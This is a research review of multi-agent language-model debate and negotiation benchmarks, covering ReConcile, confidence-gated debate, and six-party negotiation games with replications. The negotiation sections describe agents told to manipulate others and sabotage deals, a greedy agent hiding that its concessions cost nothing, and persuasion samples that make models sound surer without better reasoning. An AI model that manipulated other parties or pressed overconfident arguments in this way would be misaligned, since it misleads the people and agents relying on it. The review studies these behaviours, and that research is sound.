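Replacing the mixed panel with copies of ChatGPT lowered the score the most, by 6.8 points. The loss of variety probably accounts for only part of this drop. ChatGPT was the weakest of the three models on this benchmark, so removing Bard and Claude 2 also lowered the panel's average ability. A run with three copies of Claude 2 would have helped to separate the two effects.

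Panels with one strong member give stronger evidence that variety helps. On StrategyQA, GPT-4 scored 75.6% alone, while ReConcile scored 87.7% with a panel of GPT-4 and two weaker models. The best debate among copies of one model scored 83.7%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a panel of GPT-4, Claude 2 and the small specialist model DeepSeekMath scored 58.3%, while its best member scored 50.5% alone. In both cases the group beat its strongest member, so it must have used what the other models got right and the strongest got wrong.

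Other work also suggests that debate works poorly among copies of the same model. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compares such debate with a majority vote over repeated answers. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, debate scored lower on all seven benchmarks that have scores for both methods, and by a wide margin on GSM8K (63.9% against 79.5%). *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which the panel's diversity and the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy determined whether debate helped.

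Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, compared answers from a mix of models with answers from a single model, before any discussion. They collected twelve independent answers to each of 1,619 questions in law, science, medicine, logic and the interpretation of stories. When the answers came from four different models, three from each, at least one of the twelve was correct for 93.6% of questions. When all twelve came from one model, the figure was between 83.4% and 87.0%, depending on the model. Correct answers from different models also had fewer reasoning steps in common, 28.5% compared with 36.9% for those from a single model.

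Majority voting gained little from this variety. It was right on 68.9% of questions for the mixed group and on 68.3% for twelve answers from the best single model. So on roughly a quarter of the questions, some model in the mixed group gave the right answer but the vote was wrong. Some of those right answers were lucky guesses, since many of the questions have only two or three options and twelve attempts will often include the right one. Discussion could help with the rest, provided the models that are wrong can recognise the better argument.

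### Samples chosen because they convince

In one of ReConcile's published examples, Bard and Claude 2 start with wrong answers, and both switch to the right one during the discussion. In another example, without convincing samples, all three models keep their first answers throughout. Chen and colleagues observed this pattern more generally when they removed the samples, which raises the question of what exactly the models learn from them.

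According to ReConcile, an agent that tries to convince another learns to argue for its position "while still being receptive to the other agent's argument". This is close to what Walton and Krabbe call a persuasion dialogue. None of the three models gains anything if another believes something false.

The method of selecting samples is less balanced than the definition. Explanations are chosen for their effect on a particular model, whose answer they must have changed from wrong to right. Every sample therefore supports a correct answer, but this selection relies on the benchmark's answers, which nobody has during a real discussion. A model that has learned what kind of explanation persuades ChatGPT can write one for a wrong answer too. The samples also don't show a model giving way to someone else's better argument.

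ReConcile scored 74.5% on StrategyQA without human explanations, 75.0% with randomly chosen ones, and 79.0% with convincing ones. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from selecting explanations that had already convinced the listening model. In ordinary debate among copies of ChatGPT, the same selection raised accuracy by only 0.8 points over random explanations. Accuracy rose in both cases, so persuasion did more good than harm on these questions.

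The samples also changed how sure the models sounded. One StrategyQA question asks whether ten gallons of seawater could crush a six-year-old, and the benchmark's answer is yes. Without the samples, Bard compared the weights of the water and the child, said the outcome would depend on several factors, and answered yes with a confidence of 0.7. With the samples, it compared the volume of the water with that of a human body, concluded the child would probably drown, and answered yes with a confidence of 0.95. The second argument is arguably worse, because the question is about crushing and not drowning, but under ReConcile's table it raises the weight of Bard's vote from 0.3 to 0.8.

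Something similar happened when Claude 2 had to say whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan. It gave the sea's average depth as 1,752 metres without the samples and 3,742 metres with them. The second figure is actually the maximum depth. The mountain is 3,776 metres high, so the answer was still right, by a margin of 34 metres. The paper includes these two examples to show the samples making models more assertive. They show that confidence can rise without any improvement in the argument, but they don't establish how often the reasoning got worse.

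This makes ReConcile hard to place in the survey's contrast between belief manipulation and conflict resolution. Its discussion is meant to resolve disagreement, but the human explanations it gives the models as samples were chosen for their power to change a model's answer. ReConcile also lacks CORE's safeguard that an agent argues only from its own beliefs. The persuasive samples are not essential, though. Date Understanding came without human explanations, so Chen and colleagues ran ReConcile there without samples, and its lead over debate was largest on that dataset.

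### How ReConcile fared with newer models

ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 are long out of date, so the 2023 results are weak evidence of what discussion adds today. Three later papers use ReConcile as a baseline for their own methods. Each changes something in the setup, and the researchers had no particular reason to get the best performance from ReConcile.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CortexDebate*, ran it with five small open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In their larger experiment, ReConcile beat a majority vote on all four benchmarks:

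| Benchmark | Majority vote | ReConcile |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 47.4 | 50.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 46.3 | 53.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1 | 30.8 |
| LongBench (long documents) | 43.4 | 48.3 |

The paper reports a sample of 1,000 questions per benchmark, which can't be right for GPQA, since the paper also describes GPQA as having only 448. The gains required giving each model more text to read, about five times as much on MATH as in the vote.

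Sun and colleagues kept ReConcile's prompts, including the place for convincing samples, but describe its final step as a majority vote, without the confidence weights. They also let it run for up to five rounds. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the scores and the share of questions with a consensus developed like this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 59.0 | 60.7 | 67.3 | 65.6 | 63.7 |
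| Questions with a consensus (%) | 73.6 | 79.3 | 94.0 | 95.8 | 98.6 |

Agreement kept growing after round 3 while the score fell by 3.7 points. Sun and colleagues blame overconfident models that dominate the discussion until the others adopt their answers. It also seems likely that the models kept discussing questions on which they already agreed, which the original algorithm's stopping rule would have prevented. Only 6% of questions lacked a consensus after round 3. If discussion had stopped on the rest, about three in five of those still under discussion would have had to go from right to wrong to produce such a fall.

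*Roundtable Policy* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes ReConcile under the name "Debate w Confidence". The study tested panels of larger commercial and open models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and used other language models to grade the results. Compared with the average single model on science questions, ReConcile scored 11.4% higher, plain debate 11.0% higher and a majority vote 5.0% higher. Discussion therefore helped considerably in this test, but ReConcile's additions to plain debate made almost no difference. Both forms of debate used about three times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the vote.

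For writing research proposals, the improvement was 8.9% with ReConcile, 5.1% with plain debate and 2.4% with the vote. The graders agreed only weakly, so these numbers are less reliable. ReConcile's trigger also makes little sense for this task, because two proposals will never be identical and a check for matching answers would always find a conflict. Yao and colleagues propose a method without discussion, in which one model merges the others' answers using a record of how well each has done in the past. On the science questions, this gave a 13.0% improvement with about a third of the tokens that debate used.

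The re-test with the newest models is also the least favourable to ReConcile. Parulekar and colleagues ran it on their 1,619 questions with the same four models, including Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3 8B. ReConcile scored 69.5%, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote over twelve independent answers and 70.3% for Mixture-of-Agents, in which models rewrite one another's answers in layers. ReConcile processed about twice as much text as the majority vote.

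Parulekar and colleagues' version has neither convincing samples nor grouped answers, and it apparently also lacks the disagreement trigger. It made an average of exactly 12.0 calls per question, which is four models answering three times whether or not they agreed. This is closer to a debate on a fixed schedule. In 24% of cases, all twelve independent answers in the voting pool were the same, so the original algorithm would presumably have skipped discussion on at least that share of questions.

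Their data allow a comparison that the 2023 paper lacks, between having models discuss their answers and collecting more independent answers. In one of their three runs, a vote over four answers, one from each model, scored 67.4%. Adding eight more independent answers raised the score to 68.9%. ReConcile, which uses the eight extra calls for discussion, scored 69.5% in the same run. More independent answers would have supplied 1.5 points of its 2.1-point advantage over the four-answer vote.

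The results behind these averages varied widely by task. Over all three runs, ReConcile beat the twelve-answer vote by 4.9 points on medical cases and by 3.1 on graduate-level science. It lost by 5.5 points on stories in which the reader has to work out where someone would look for an object. Parulekar and colleagues suggest that the models may have persuaded one another to accept the same wrong answer on these stories.

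## Six-party negotiation games: conflict of interest on a fixed schedule

The other work the survey cites for its claim about conflict detection is a set of games in which the agents have different goals from the start. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) adapted the first game in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* from a role-play exercise for teaching negotiation, and released the code as LLM-Deliberation. A company wants to build a sports complex on the coast and needs the support of other parties. In the version whose score sheets they printed in full, the company is Eventix and the site is Aberdeen. The other five parties are the Ministry of Culture and Sport, the Green Alliance, the local workers' union, the governor and a group of neighbouring cities. A language model plays each party.

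### One deal on six score sheets

The parties have to settle five issues: the size of the government grant, how much Eventix may build offshore, how strictly it must protect the environment, what it pays the neighbouring cities, and how many of the jobs go to union members. Each issue has three to five options. A deal consists of one option per issue, so there are 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 720 possible deals.

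Each party has a secret score sheet that assigns points to every option. Its score for a deal is the sum of the points for the five chosen options, up to a maximum of 100. It also has a secret minimum, which is normally what it receives if there is no deal. Write Sᵢ for party i's score and τᵢ for its minimum, with Eventix as party 1 and the ministry as party 2. A deal passes if

S₁ ≥ τ₁, S₂ ≥ τ₂, and Sᵢ ≥ τᵢ for at least five of the six parties

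Eventix and the ministry can therefore each block a deal, while any one of the other four can lose out. Here is how these two parties score a moderate deal:

| Issue | Option in this deal | Eventix | Ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government grant | £1.5 billion | 29 | 26 |
| Location | Mostly onshore, a few buildings offshore | 8 | 11 |
| Environment | Preserve the present balance | 7 | 20 |
| Payment to neighbouring cities | £200 million | 10 | 15 |
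| Jobs | One union member for every non-member | 10 | 4 |
| Total | | 64 | 76 |
| Minimum | | 55 | 65 |

Both accept. The next table compares this deal with the one Eventix would like best and with a version that requires Eventix to improve the environment instead of preserving the balance:

| Party | Minimum | Eventix's ideal deal | Moderate deal | Moderate deal, stricter on the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
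| Eventix | 55 | 100 | 64 | 57 |
| Ministry | 65 | 19 | 76 | 81 |
| Neighbouring cities | 31 | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| Green Alliance | 50 | 0 | 47 | 77 |
| Governor | 30 | 76 | 62 | 54 |
| Workers' union | 50 | 45 | 71 | 71 |

Only Eventix and the governor would accept Eventix's ideal deal. Five parties would accept the moderate deal, which is enough for it to pass, but the Green Alliance falls three points short. The stricter version satisfies all six. Eventix gives up seven points for it, but under its instructions it gains a bonus of ten if everyone agrees. Abdelnabi and colleagues count 55 deals that pass among the 720, and only 12 of those satisfy all six parties.

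### Twenty-four turns, whatever anyone proposes

Eventix opens with its ideal deal. The agents then take 24 turns in total, in four passes through the group, each in a new random order. The paper calls each turn a round, but this report uses "round" for a full pass, so the game has four rounds. On its turn, an agent receives its instructions, its score sheet, the last six public messages and any plan it wrote on its previous turn. It first reasons in a private scratchpad. Then it writes a short public message that supports an earlier deal or proposes a new one, without revealing any scores. Finally, it writes a private plan for its next turn, which serves as its memory because it no longer sees older messages.

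After the last turn, Eventix makes a final proposal. The instructions mention a vote, but the agents never cast one. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) points out that the software compares each party's score with its minimum and counts the party as agreeing if the score is high enough. The other five agents can influence the result only by getting Eventix to propose something better for them.

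The designers wrote the conflict into the score sheets and set the schedule of turns in advance, and no part of the system checks for conflict. If Eventix opened with a deal that suited everyone, the agents would still take all 24 turns. An agent may notice in its scratchpad that two parties disagree about the grant, which can change what it proposes but not whether or when anyone speaks. The survey's description of conflict detection as the trigger for communication therefore fits these games only loosely.

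The fixed schedule also has a drawback. In every GPT-4 game with the best prompt, Eventix proposed an acceptable deal at some point, but its final proposal was acceptable in only 81% of games. In the rest, it moved away from an acceptable deal. A stopping rule could have prevented this. For example, the agents could vote on each proposal by Eventix and end the game when one passes. Their votes would reveal little about their scores, although agents might vote no in the hope of a better offer.

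### Which instructions helped GPT-4 agree

Abdelnabi and colleagues divided the private reasoning into steps. An agent could score the deals already proposed, infer what the other parties want, generate three candidate deals above its own minimum, select one deal, and plan its next turn. They removed steps in various combinations and ran about 20 games with each prompt:

| Steps in the GPT-4 prompt | At least five parties agree (%) | All six agree (%) |
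|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 0 |
| All five | 15 | 10 |
| No candidate deals | 45 | 5 |
| No candidate deals, no plan | 28 | 4 |
| No candidate deals, no scoring of earlier deals | 81 | 33 |
| Only selection and plan | 60 | 15 |

The agents reached more agreements when they did less calculation of their own scores. With candidate deals in the prompt, GPT-4 tended to choose the one that scored highest for itself. The agreement rate fell from 81% to 60% when the prompt did not ask it to infer the other agents' preferences.

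But the agents could have made those inferences without the conversation. In a separate test, Abdelnabi and colleagues asked each agent, before any messages, to guess which option every other party preferred on each issue. GPT-4 was right 61% of the time and GPT-3.5 42%. Agents can infer a good deal about what each party wants from the names and the shared description of the project.

These results are now dated, and they were not robust even at the time. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, tested all 16 combinations of four of the steps on two other models. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, reached a five-party deal in 80% to 95% of games whichever steps it used. GPT-4o mini ranged from 5% to 65%, and its best result came with none of the four steps. They also found that the original evaluation script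 lowered the proposer's minimum by ten points in every game, apparently because of the bonus for unanimity, and so counted some failed deals as successes.

In the same study, when a model left out the marker around its public message, the software sent its whole output to the other agents, including the plans in its private scratchpad. This fault caused most of the leaks of confidential information in the study's runs. It hardly affected GPT-4, which kept to the format, but weaker models sometimes revealed their plans this way.

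Later models usually succeed at the basic game. DeepSeek trained two models on the output of its reasoning model R1. One reached five-party deals in 90% of games and unanimous deals in 65%, while the other reached five-party deals in 95% and unanimous deals in 55%.

### Greedy and adversarial negotiators

In the standard game, every agent has instructions to compromise and to prefer any deal above its minimum to no deal. Abdelnabi and colleagues also ran games in which one or two agents were greedy. A greedy agent still aims for a deal but tries to get as many points as possible. The other agents aren't told this and can observe only what it proposes and how it argues.

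In one published turn, a greedy Green Alliance notes in its scratchpad that it has no stake in the grant, the payments to other cities or the jobs. It then tells the others that it is flexible on these issues and will support their preferences if they support stricter environmental rules. The offer contains no false statements, and conceding issues that don't matter to you is ordinary bargaining, but the other parties don't know that the alliance is giving up nothing.

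The proposer's reasoning at the end of one greedy game shows how such pressure can ruin a deal. Eventix notes that everyone has accepted onshore building and the strictest environmental option, which together give the Green Alliance its full 100 points. The deal Eventix first considers would give it only 44 points, and it needs 55, so it raises the grant to £2 billion and cuts the payment to neighbouring cities to £100 million. This brings Eventix to exactly 55, and it predicts that the proposal will probably lead to an agreement. But the alliance's gain left too little to satisfy both Eventix and the ministry, the two parties with a veto. By the printed score sheets, the ministry would get 54 points and needs 65, so the deal fails.

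An adversarial agent has the opposite incentive, because it gets 150 points if the talks collapse, more than it could get from any deal. Its instructions suggest isolating one party by pushing for deals that this party will oppose and others might support. In some games the instructions name the victim, and in others the adversary chooses one. The instructions also recommend using issues the adversary doesn't care about to manipulate others.

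Carrasco Pollo and colleagues repeated these games with two other models. The table gives the percentage of games in which at least five parties agreed, or all five others when one agent was adversarial:

| Variant | GPT-4 (original) | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compromising | 81 | 55 | 85 |
| Environmental party greedy | 57 | 80 | 95 |
| Proposer greedy | 27 | 45 | 50 |
| Two parties that favour the project greedy | 65 | 95 | 75 |
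| Everyone greedy | 26 | 50 | 15 |
| Adversary chooses its victim | 63 | 90 | 85 |
| Adversary has an assigned victim | 58 | 70 | 85 |

With about 20 games in each cell, a difference of 25 points can easily be due to chance. The damage from a greedy proposer is the most consistent result, which makes sense because the proposer writes the final deal. The adversary lowered GPT-4's success rate but not that of the other two models. García and colleagues, using GPT-4o mini and a smaller version of Qwen, also found that adversaries did little to prevent agreement.

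The effects on individual parties' scores were more consistent. In the original games, greedy agents scored higher, and the adversary's assigned victim did worse in the final deal than when the adversary chose its own victim. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues replicated both results. Abdelnabi and colleagues observed that an attack works better when the adversary's demands match what the proposer and the ministry already want, since the three then form a coalition against the victim. When the adversary's demands ran against the majority, other agents often noticed. One agent wrote in its scratchpad that only the Green Alliance had made a very different proposal, and sided with the majority.

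All these variants use the same turns and the same score sheets for the issues. They differ in one agent's instructions and, for the adversary, in its reward for failure. The purpose of talking therefore depends on the agents' incentives, much as it does in hidden-role games. An adversary rewarded for failure can use each of its turns to prevent a deal, although the procedure was designed for reaching one.

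### A proposer that talks to nobody

García and colleagues tested whether the conversation was needed. They gave the proposer its usual instructions and its opening deal but no other agents to talk to. In one version, it reasoned once and immediately made its final proposal. In the other, it went over its reasoning and plans for six calls before deciding. The full game takes about 25 calls.

With GPT-4o mini, the six talking agents reached a five-party deal in 80% of games. The lone proposer did so in 80% of games with six calls and in 90% with a single call. With Qwen 2.5 32B, the talking agents succeeded in 60% of games. The lone proposer also found a five-party deal, but it produces the same output every time, so this counts as one result rather than a 100% success rate.

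The reason becomes clear if one imagines being Eventix. The shared description states that the Green Alliance fears for seals and whales, that the neighbouring cities want compensation, and that the ministry pays the grant. It isn't hard to guess which end of each scale these parties prefer. So Eventix can simply split the difference. Three of the issues have a middle option: limited offshore building, preserving the environmental balance and paying £200 million. The grant and the jobs have two middle options each, which leaves four deals in the middle of the range:

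| Grant | Union members to non-members | Eventix's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1.5 billion | 1:1 | 64 | Passes |
| £1.5 billion | 2:1 | 59 | Passes |
| £1 billion | 1:1 | 55 | Passes |
| £1 billion | 2:1 | 50 | Fails, below Eventix's minimum |

Eventix can rule out the last deal by itself, because it knows its own score sheet. Any of the other three will pass. Eventix only needs to know the direction of the other parties' preferences to work this out. But it couldn't know that the Green Alliance is three points short in each case, so it would have to guess or ask to find a unanimous deal.

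García and colleagues conclude that the benchmark mainly measures how well a model can infer a compromise from the description and follow the required format. Contrary to the original claim, they say, it fails to measure communication and negotiation. After correcting what they describe as a bug, they count 77 acceptable deals in the basic game. Of these, 62 are on the Pareto front, meaning that no other deal makes some party better off without making another worse off. Once the proposer has found an acceptable deal, there is usually no change that everyone would welcome, so the task is to find any deal that passes, and only the proposer has to find it.

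This last point is a little too strong, because some acceptable deals are much better for the group than others, with average scores per party ranging from 51.5 to 69.8. In the two moderate deals above, moving to the stricter environmental rule lowers Eventix's score by seven points before any bonus and the governor's by eight, but raises the Green Alliance's by 30. A measure that only records whether a deal passes doesn't capture what the parties could gain by negotiating over such changes.

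The finding that a lone agent does as well as agents that talk also has exceptions, all based on ten games or fewer. With a prompt that included all the reasoning steps, the lone GPT-4o mini succeeded in 30% of games, against 70% for the talking agents. In the greedy version, Qwen agents that talked reached a deal in 30% of games and the lone agent in none. With the prompt used in the main comparison, Qwen agents that talked reached a unanimous deal in three games out of ten, and the lone agent in none. García and colleagues kept their claim qualified in the journal article, writing that single agents do comparably well "in many scenarios".

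The greedy and adversarial games are better evidence that messages matter. The compromising agents are not told anyone else's instructions, so if the proposer's deals shift towards a greedy agent or against a victim, something in the conversation must have caused the shift. Talking may therefore affect how the parties divide the gains even where it does not affect whether a deal passes, which is the original benchmark's headline result.

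### Passing a deal around without words

Abdelnabi and colleagues had their own baseline, in which simple rules replace the language models. It starts with a random deal. Each party in turn changes the options most important to it until the deal reaches that party's minimum score, then passes the deal on. The parties interact without exchanging arguments, and unlike the lone proposer, they can use everyone's secret scores.

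Carrasco Pollo and colleagues couldn't reproduce the reported results, partly because the original description doesn't define which options count as important. They wrote a version in which each party goes through the issues in random order. The table compares both versions with GPT-4, as the percentage of games with at least five parties in agreement, followed by the percentage with all six:

| Game | Original rules | Random-order rules | GPT-4 agents |
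|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 37 / 28 | 63 / 47 | 81 / 33 |
| Game 1 | 46 / 22 | 79 / 70 | 65 / 10 |
| Game 2 | 62 / 20 | 68 / 58 | 70 / 40 |
| Game 3 | 79 / 28 | 83 / 82 | 86 / 81 |

GPT-4 does clearly better than the random-order rules only at five-party deals in the basic game. On unanimous deals, the rules match or beat it in all four games. A procedure that gives every party a chance to repair the deal using its own score sheet will often end with a deal that suits everyone. The language-model agents have the same private information, but they can only recommend changes, and Eventix decides whether to include them in the final proposal.

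Abdelnabi and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply to either critique. Their revised paper, which they presented at NeurIPS in 2024, came out before both. In it, they report that large models significantly outperform random and rule-based baselines. This holds for their own rules in the basic game but much less for the random-order version. They also add games with seven parties, six issues and 2,880 deals.

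Their best answer might be to make the games harder. When they raised the parties' minimums until only 17 of the 720 deals passed, GPT-4's success rate fell from 81% to 30%. Splitting the difference is less likely to work when so few deals pass, and the proposer would have more to learn from the others. García and colleagues did not run the lone proposer on those versions. They recommend that a future benchmark let the agents cast their own votes and that its designers check that an agent does poorly without communicating.

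### Shared goals and divided information

One way to give agents a reason to talk is to give each only part of the information it needs. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with agents that share a single reward and so have no conflict of interest. In one task, two agents plan a dinner menu. Each sees about half of the ingredients in stock and knows how one of the two guests rates the dishes. A menu earns the sum of the guests' ratings, or nothing if it requires more ingredients than are in stock. In a second version, the agents get incomplete descriptions of the guests in words. In the third task, three agents divide up jobs, for example in a cafeteria. Each knows its own time and skills but sees only part of the shared budget.

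Disagreement triggers communication more directly here than in the stakeholder games. On each turn, an agent estimates the full situation, works out a plan and decides whether to accept the current proposal. If it declines, it writes a message to the others. Rejection therefore keeps the exchange going, for up to six rounds. In the cafeteria task, only the leader agent can end the discussion.

Wang and colleagues compared these agents with a single agent that received all the information at once and decided without discussion. For the job-sharing task, they also let several agents discuss when each had all the information. The scores below are percentages of the best possible reward, for agents without a calculator or solver:

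| Model, job-sharing task | One agent, all information | Several agents, divided information | Several agents, all information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 91.7 | 80.3 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 53.5 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 58.5 | 60.1 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40.5 | 49.7 | 55.0 |

Dividing the information lowered the scores of the two stronger models, and conversation made up for only part of the loss. The losses were even larger in some menu tasks. GPT-5.1 scored 90.7 with the complete written descriptions of the guests and 56.0 when two agents each had a part. GPT-4.1-mini's score fell from 94.6 to 12.1 on the version with numerical ratings.

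In principle, the agents needed to communicate to find the best plan, because it depends on facts that no single agent has. But Wang and colleagues ran no version in which the agents stayed silent, so the size of the benefit is unknown. An agent that sees half the ingredients could still put together a modest menu that works. Given García and colleagues' result, a comparison with silent agents would be the most valuable addition.

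The last column of the table shows a different benefit. Those agents had no information to share but still did better than a single agent, by 3.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 21.0 for GLM-4.7. They had more calls to find mistakes in, so a single agent that checked its own plan several times might have gained as much. Wang and colleagues turned off the models' built-in reasoning, which would normally do some of that checking.

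In one cafeteria example, the single agent considered giving a worker three jobs that take two, two and three hours. It noted that the total of seven hours exceeded the worker's limit of six, but assigned all three anyway. When several agents handled the same case, the overloaded worker was itself an agent. It rejected the leader's proposal for exceeding its limits, and the group didn't adopt the plan.

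## Systems that decide whether a debate is worth opening

The agents in the negotiation games take all their turns even if the first proposal would have passed. When a question has a correct answer, a system can be more selective about when to open a debate, and several designers have added gates that estimate whether one is likely to help.

Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, measured what a system without a gate wastes. They compared the answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash gave alone with the outcome of a debate in which one agent defends the answer, a second challenges it and a third acts as judge. The table shows three of their six tests:

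| Test | Alone, % correct | Repaired by debate (%) | Broken by debate (%) | After debate, % correct | Tokens per question, alone / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 76.6 | 11.9 | 6.6 | 81.9 | 653 / 4,034 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 71.3 | 19.1 | 14.0 | 76.4 | 618 / 3,446 |
| OKVQA (questions about pictures) | 88.3 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 89.8 | 1,945 / 7,803 |

Debate raised accuracy on all six tests but used about four to six times as many tokens. On MedQA, debate corrected some wrong answers but also made some right answers wrong, which cancelled out more than half of the corrections. A system that could perfectly predict when debate helps would use it only on the 11.9% of questions where it corrects a wrong answer, and would score 88.5%.

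The benefit of debate also depends on the system's initial confidence. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) describes a system that labels how the parts of an argument relate to each other. Debating every item changed 249 labels for the better and 236 for the worse. Where the first prediction had a confidence margin above 0.8, debate changed 49 labels, 62% of them for the worse. Where the margin was below 0.6, debate clearly improved more labels than it worsened. Debating only the least certain 14% of items avoided most of the harmful changes.

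Some systems compare answers from several agents and open a debate if they conflict. Others use one agent's uncertainty to predict whether a second agent would disagree. Prediction takes less compute because most questions then need only one answer, but it fails when the agent is confident and wrong.

### Debating only the questions on which models disagree

An early system, described in *Examining Inter-Consistency of Large Language Models Collaboration* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2023), had two models answer multiple-choice questions about everyday situations and sent only the questions they answered differently to debate. The models took turns arguing until one conceded or they reached a limit, usually six turns. Pairs of different models disagreed on roughly 20% to 30% of questions.

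On PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about physical tasks, ChatGPT was right on 80.7% of questions, the older OpenAI model text-davinci-003 on 76.9%, and both on 68.6%. So they disagreed on 20.5% and gave the same wrong answer on 10.9%, which they never debated. The pair scored 84.6% after debate, so they settled about 78% of their disagreements correctly, compared with the 50% expected from a coin flip.

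Debating a weaker partner could also lower a model's accuracy. On PIQA, GPT-4 scored 95.2% by itself and 92.7% after debating with ChatGPT, because it gave way in about a tenth of their disagreements. A majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two models. Xiong and colleagues also tested groups of three, where a vote was possible, but didn't report one.

### One agent's confidence as the trigger

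Eo, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Debate Only When Necessary*, dispensed with the second answer. One agent responds, and the software computes a confidence score from the probabilities the model gave to the n tokens it wrote:

c = (1/n) Σᵢ P(tᵢ)

If the first agent's confidence is above a threshold, its answer is final. This confidence is calculated from the model's probabilities, or stated by the agent if the model doesn't expose them. Otherwise, when confidence is too low, two more agents answer the question, each of the three reads the other two responses and their confidence scores, and all three revise. A majority vote or a judge then picks the final answer. With voting, a debated question takes six model calls instead of one.

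This gate detects uncertainty over wording, averaged across the whole response. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, 99 with a probability of 0.95 and one, the token that gives the answer, with a probability of 0.5. The average is 0.946, which is high enough to skip the debate at 0.9, the highest threshold in the main experiments, even though the model was uncertain about the answer.

Eo and colleagues tested five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen 2.5 72B, on 756 questions from MuSR (reasoning about long stories, such as murder mysteries) and 229 from StrategyQA. The voting version of their system averaged 1.0 to 3.2 calls per question and scored higher than debating every question in seven of ten comparisons. With GPT-4o-mini on MuSR, it scored 57.1% with an average of 1.8 calls, compared with 57.3% for a six-call debate and 55.9% for a majority vote over nine answers.

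The paper did not compare the gated system with a vote that used the same amount of compute. The nine-answer vote used several times as much and usually did worse, which favours the gate, but it may have been a weak baseline. The paper reports a temperature of 0 for its experiments, which makes a model repeat itself, so the nine answers may have varied little. A vote over two or three varied answers would have been a better test of whether selective debate beats selective sampling.

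Debate can't account for all of the gains either. With Llama 3.3 70B on StrategyQA, the average of 1.07 calls means that the gate opened three debates in 229 questions, but the system got five more answers right than the single-agent baseline. Three debates can correct at most three answers, so the first agent must already have done better than the baseline, perhaps because of a different prompt.

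With gating at a threshold of 0.9, 87% of Llama 3.3 70B's answer changes on StrategyQA went from wrong to right, compared with 40% in ungated debate. For a panel of mixed models, the share was lower with gating (53%) than without it (69%).

### What raising the threshold buys

A higher threshold sends more questions to debate. This costs more and lets fewer errors through, but it also exposes more right answers to being overturned. In an invented example, an agent answers 1,000 questions, 150 of them wrongly, and its confidence scores match its accuracy:

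| Confidence | Questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 100 | 35 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 50 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 45 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 20 |

With one call for a skipped question and six for a debated one, the thresholds compare as follows:

| Threshold | Debates | Calls | Errors never debated | Right answers exposed to debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | 1,500 | 115 | 65 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 2,500 | 65 | 215 |
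| 0.9 | 600 | 4,000 | 20 | 470 |
| Debate everything | 1,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 850 |

Moving from 0.7 to 0.8 takes 20 extra calls for each further error that reaches a debate. Moving from 0.9 to debating everything takes 100. Suppose debate repairs a share r of wrong answers and breaks a share b of right ones. For an answer with a probability c of being right, debate helps on average only if

r(1 − c) > bc, which means c < r / (r + b)

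If debate corrects 40% of wrong answers and makes 10% of right answers wrong, it breaks even when the initial answer has an 80% chance of being right. Above that, debate uses extra compute and lowers accuracy on average. For example, debating 200 questions with a 75% chance of being right gains 20 correct answers and loses 15, while debating 300 questions with an 85% chance gains 18 and loses about 26.

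The best threshold varies by task. Based on the repair and break rates that Fan and colleagues measured, it would be about 0.77 for GSM8K, 0.86 for MedQA and 0.92 for OKVQA. These estimates assume the rates are the same at every level of confidence, which is unlikely, since an agent is probably less likely to change an answer it is confident in.

Eo and colleagues published a real example with Llama 3.1 8B on StrategyQA. With no debates, 162 of 229 answers were right. Debating the 9 least confident answers lowered the total to 160, debating the next 61 raised it to 163, and debating another 46 raised it to 164. Debating the remaining 113 brought it back to 162. These totals roughly follow the pattern the formula predicts, but they differ by at most four answers. Under the statistical test the paper uses to choose a threshold, any score above about 66.5% counts as no worse than the best score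 of 71.6%, and all five totals are above that cutoff.

### Why the gate depends on calibration

The formula works only if c is the probability of being right. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. If a model instead gives a confidence of 0.85 for answers that are right 75% of the time, a gate set at 0.8 will skip debates that would have helped.

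A gate can still work when its scores are all too high, as long as answers with higher scores are more often right. The designer then needs questions with known answers to find the right cut-off. Eo and colleagues chose theirs by comparing accuracy on the evaluation data. Fan and colleagues criticise this because a system in real use has no such answers. When Fan and colleagues ran the same gate at a fixed cut-off of 0.8, it raised GSM8K accuracy by only 1.3 points, while debating every question raised it by 5.1. They also found that wrong answers often had high scores, sometimes higher than right ones, and changing the cut-off cannot correct that ranking.

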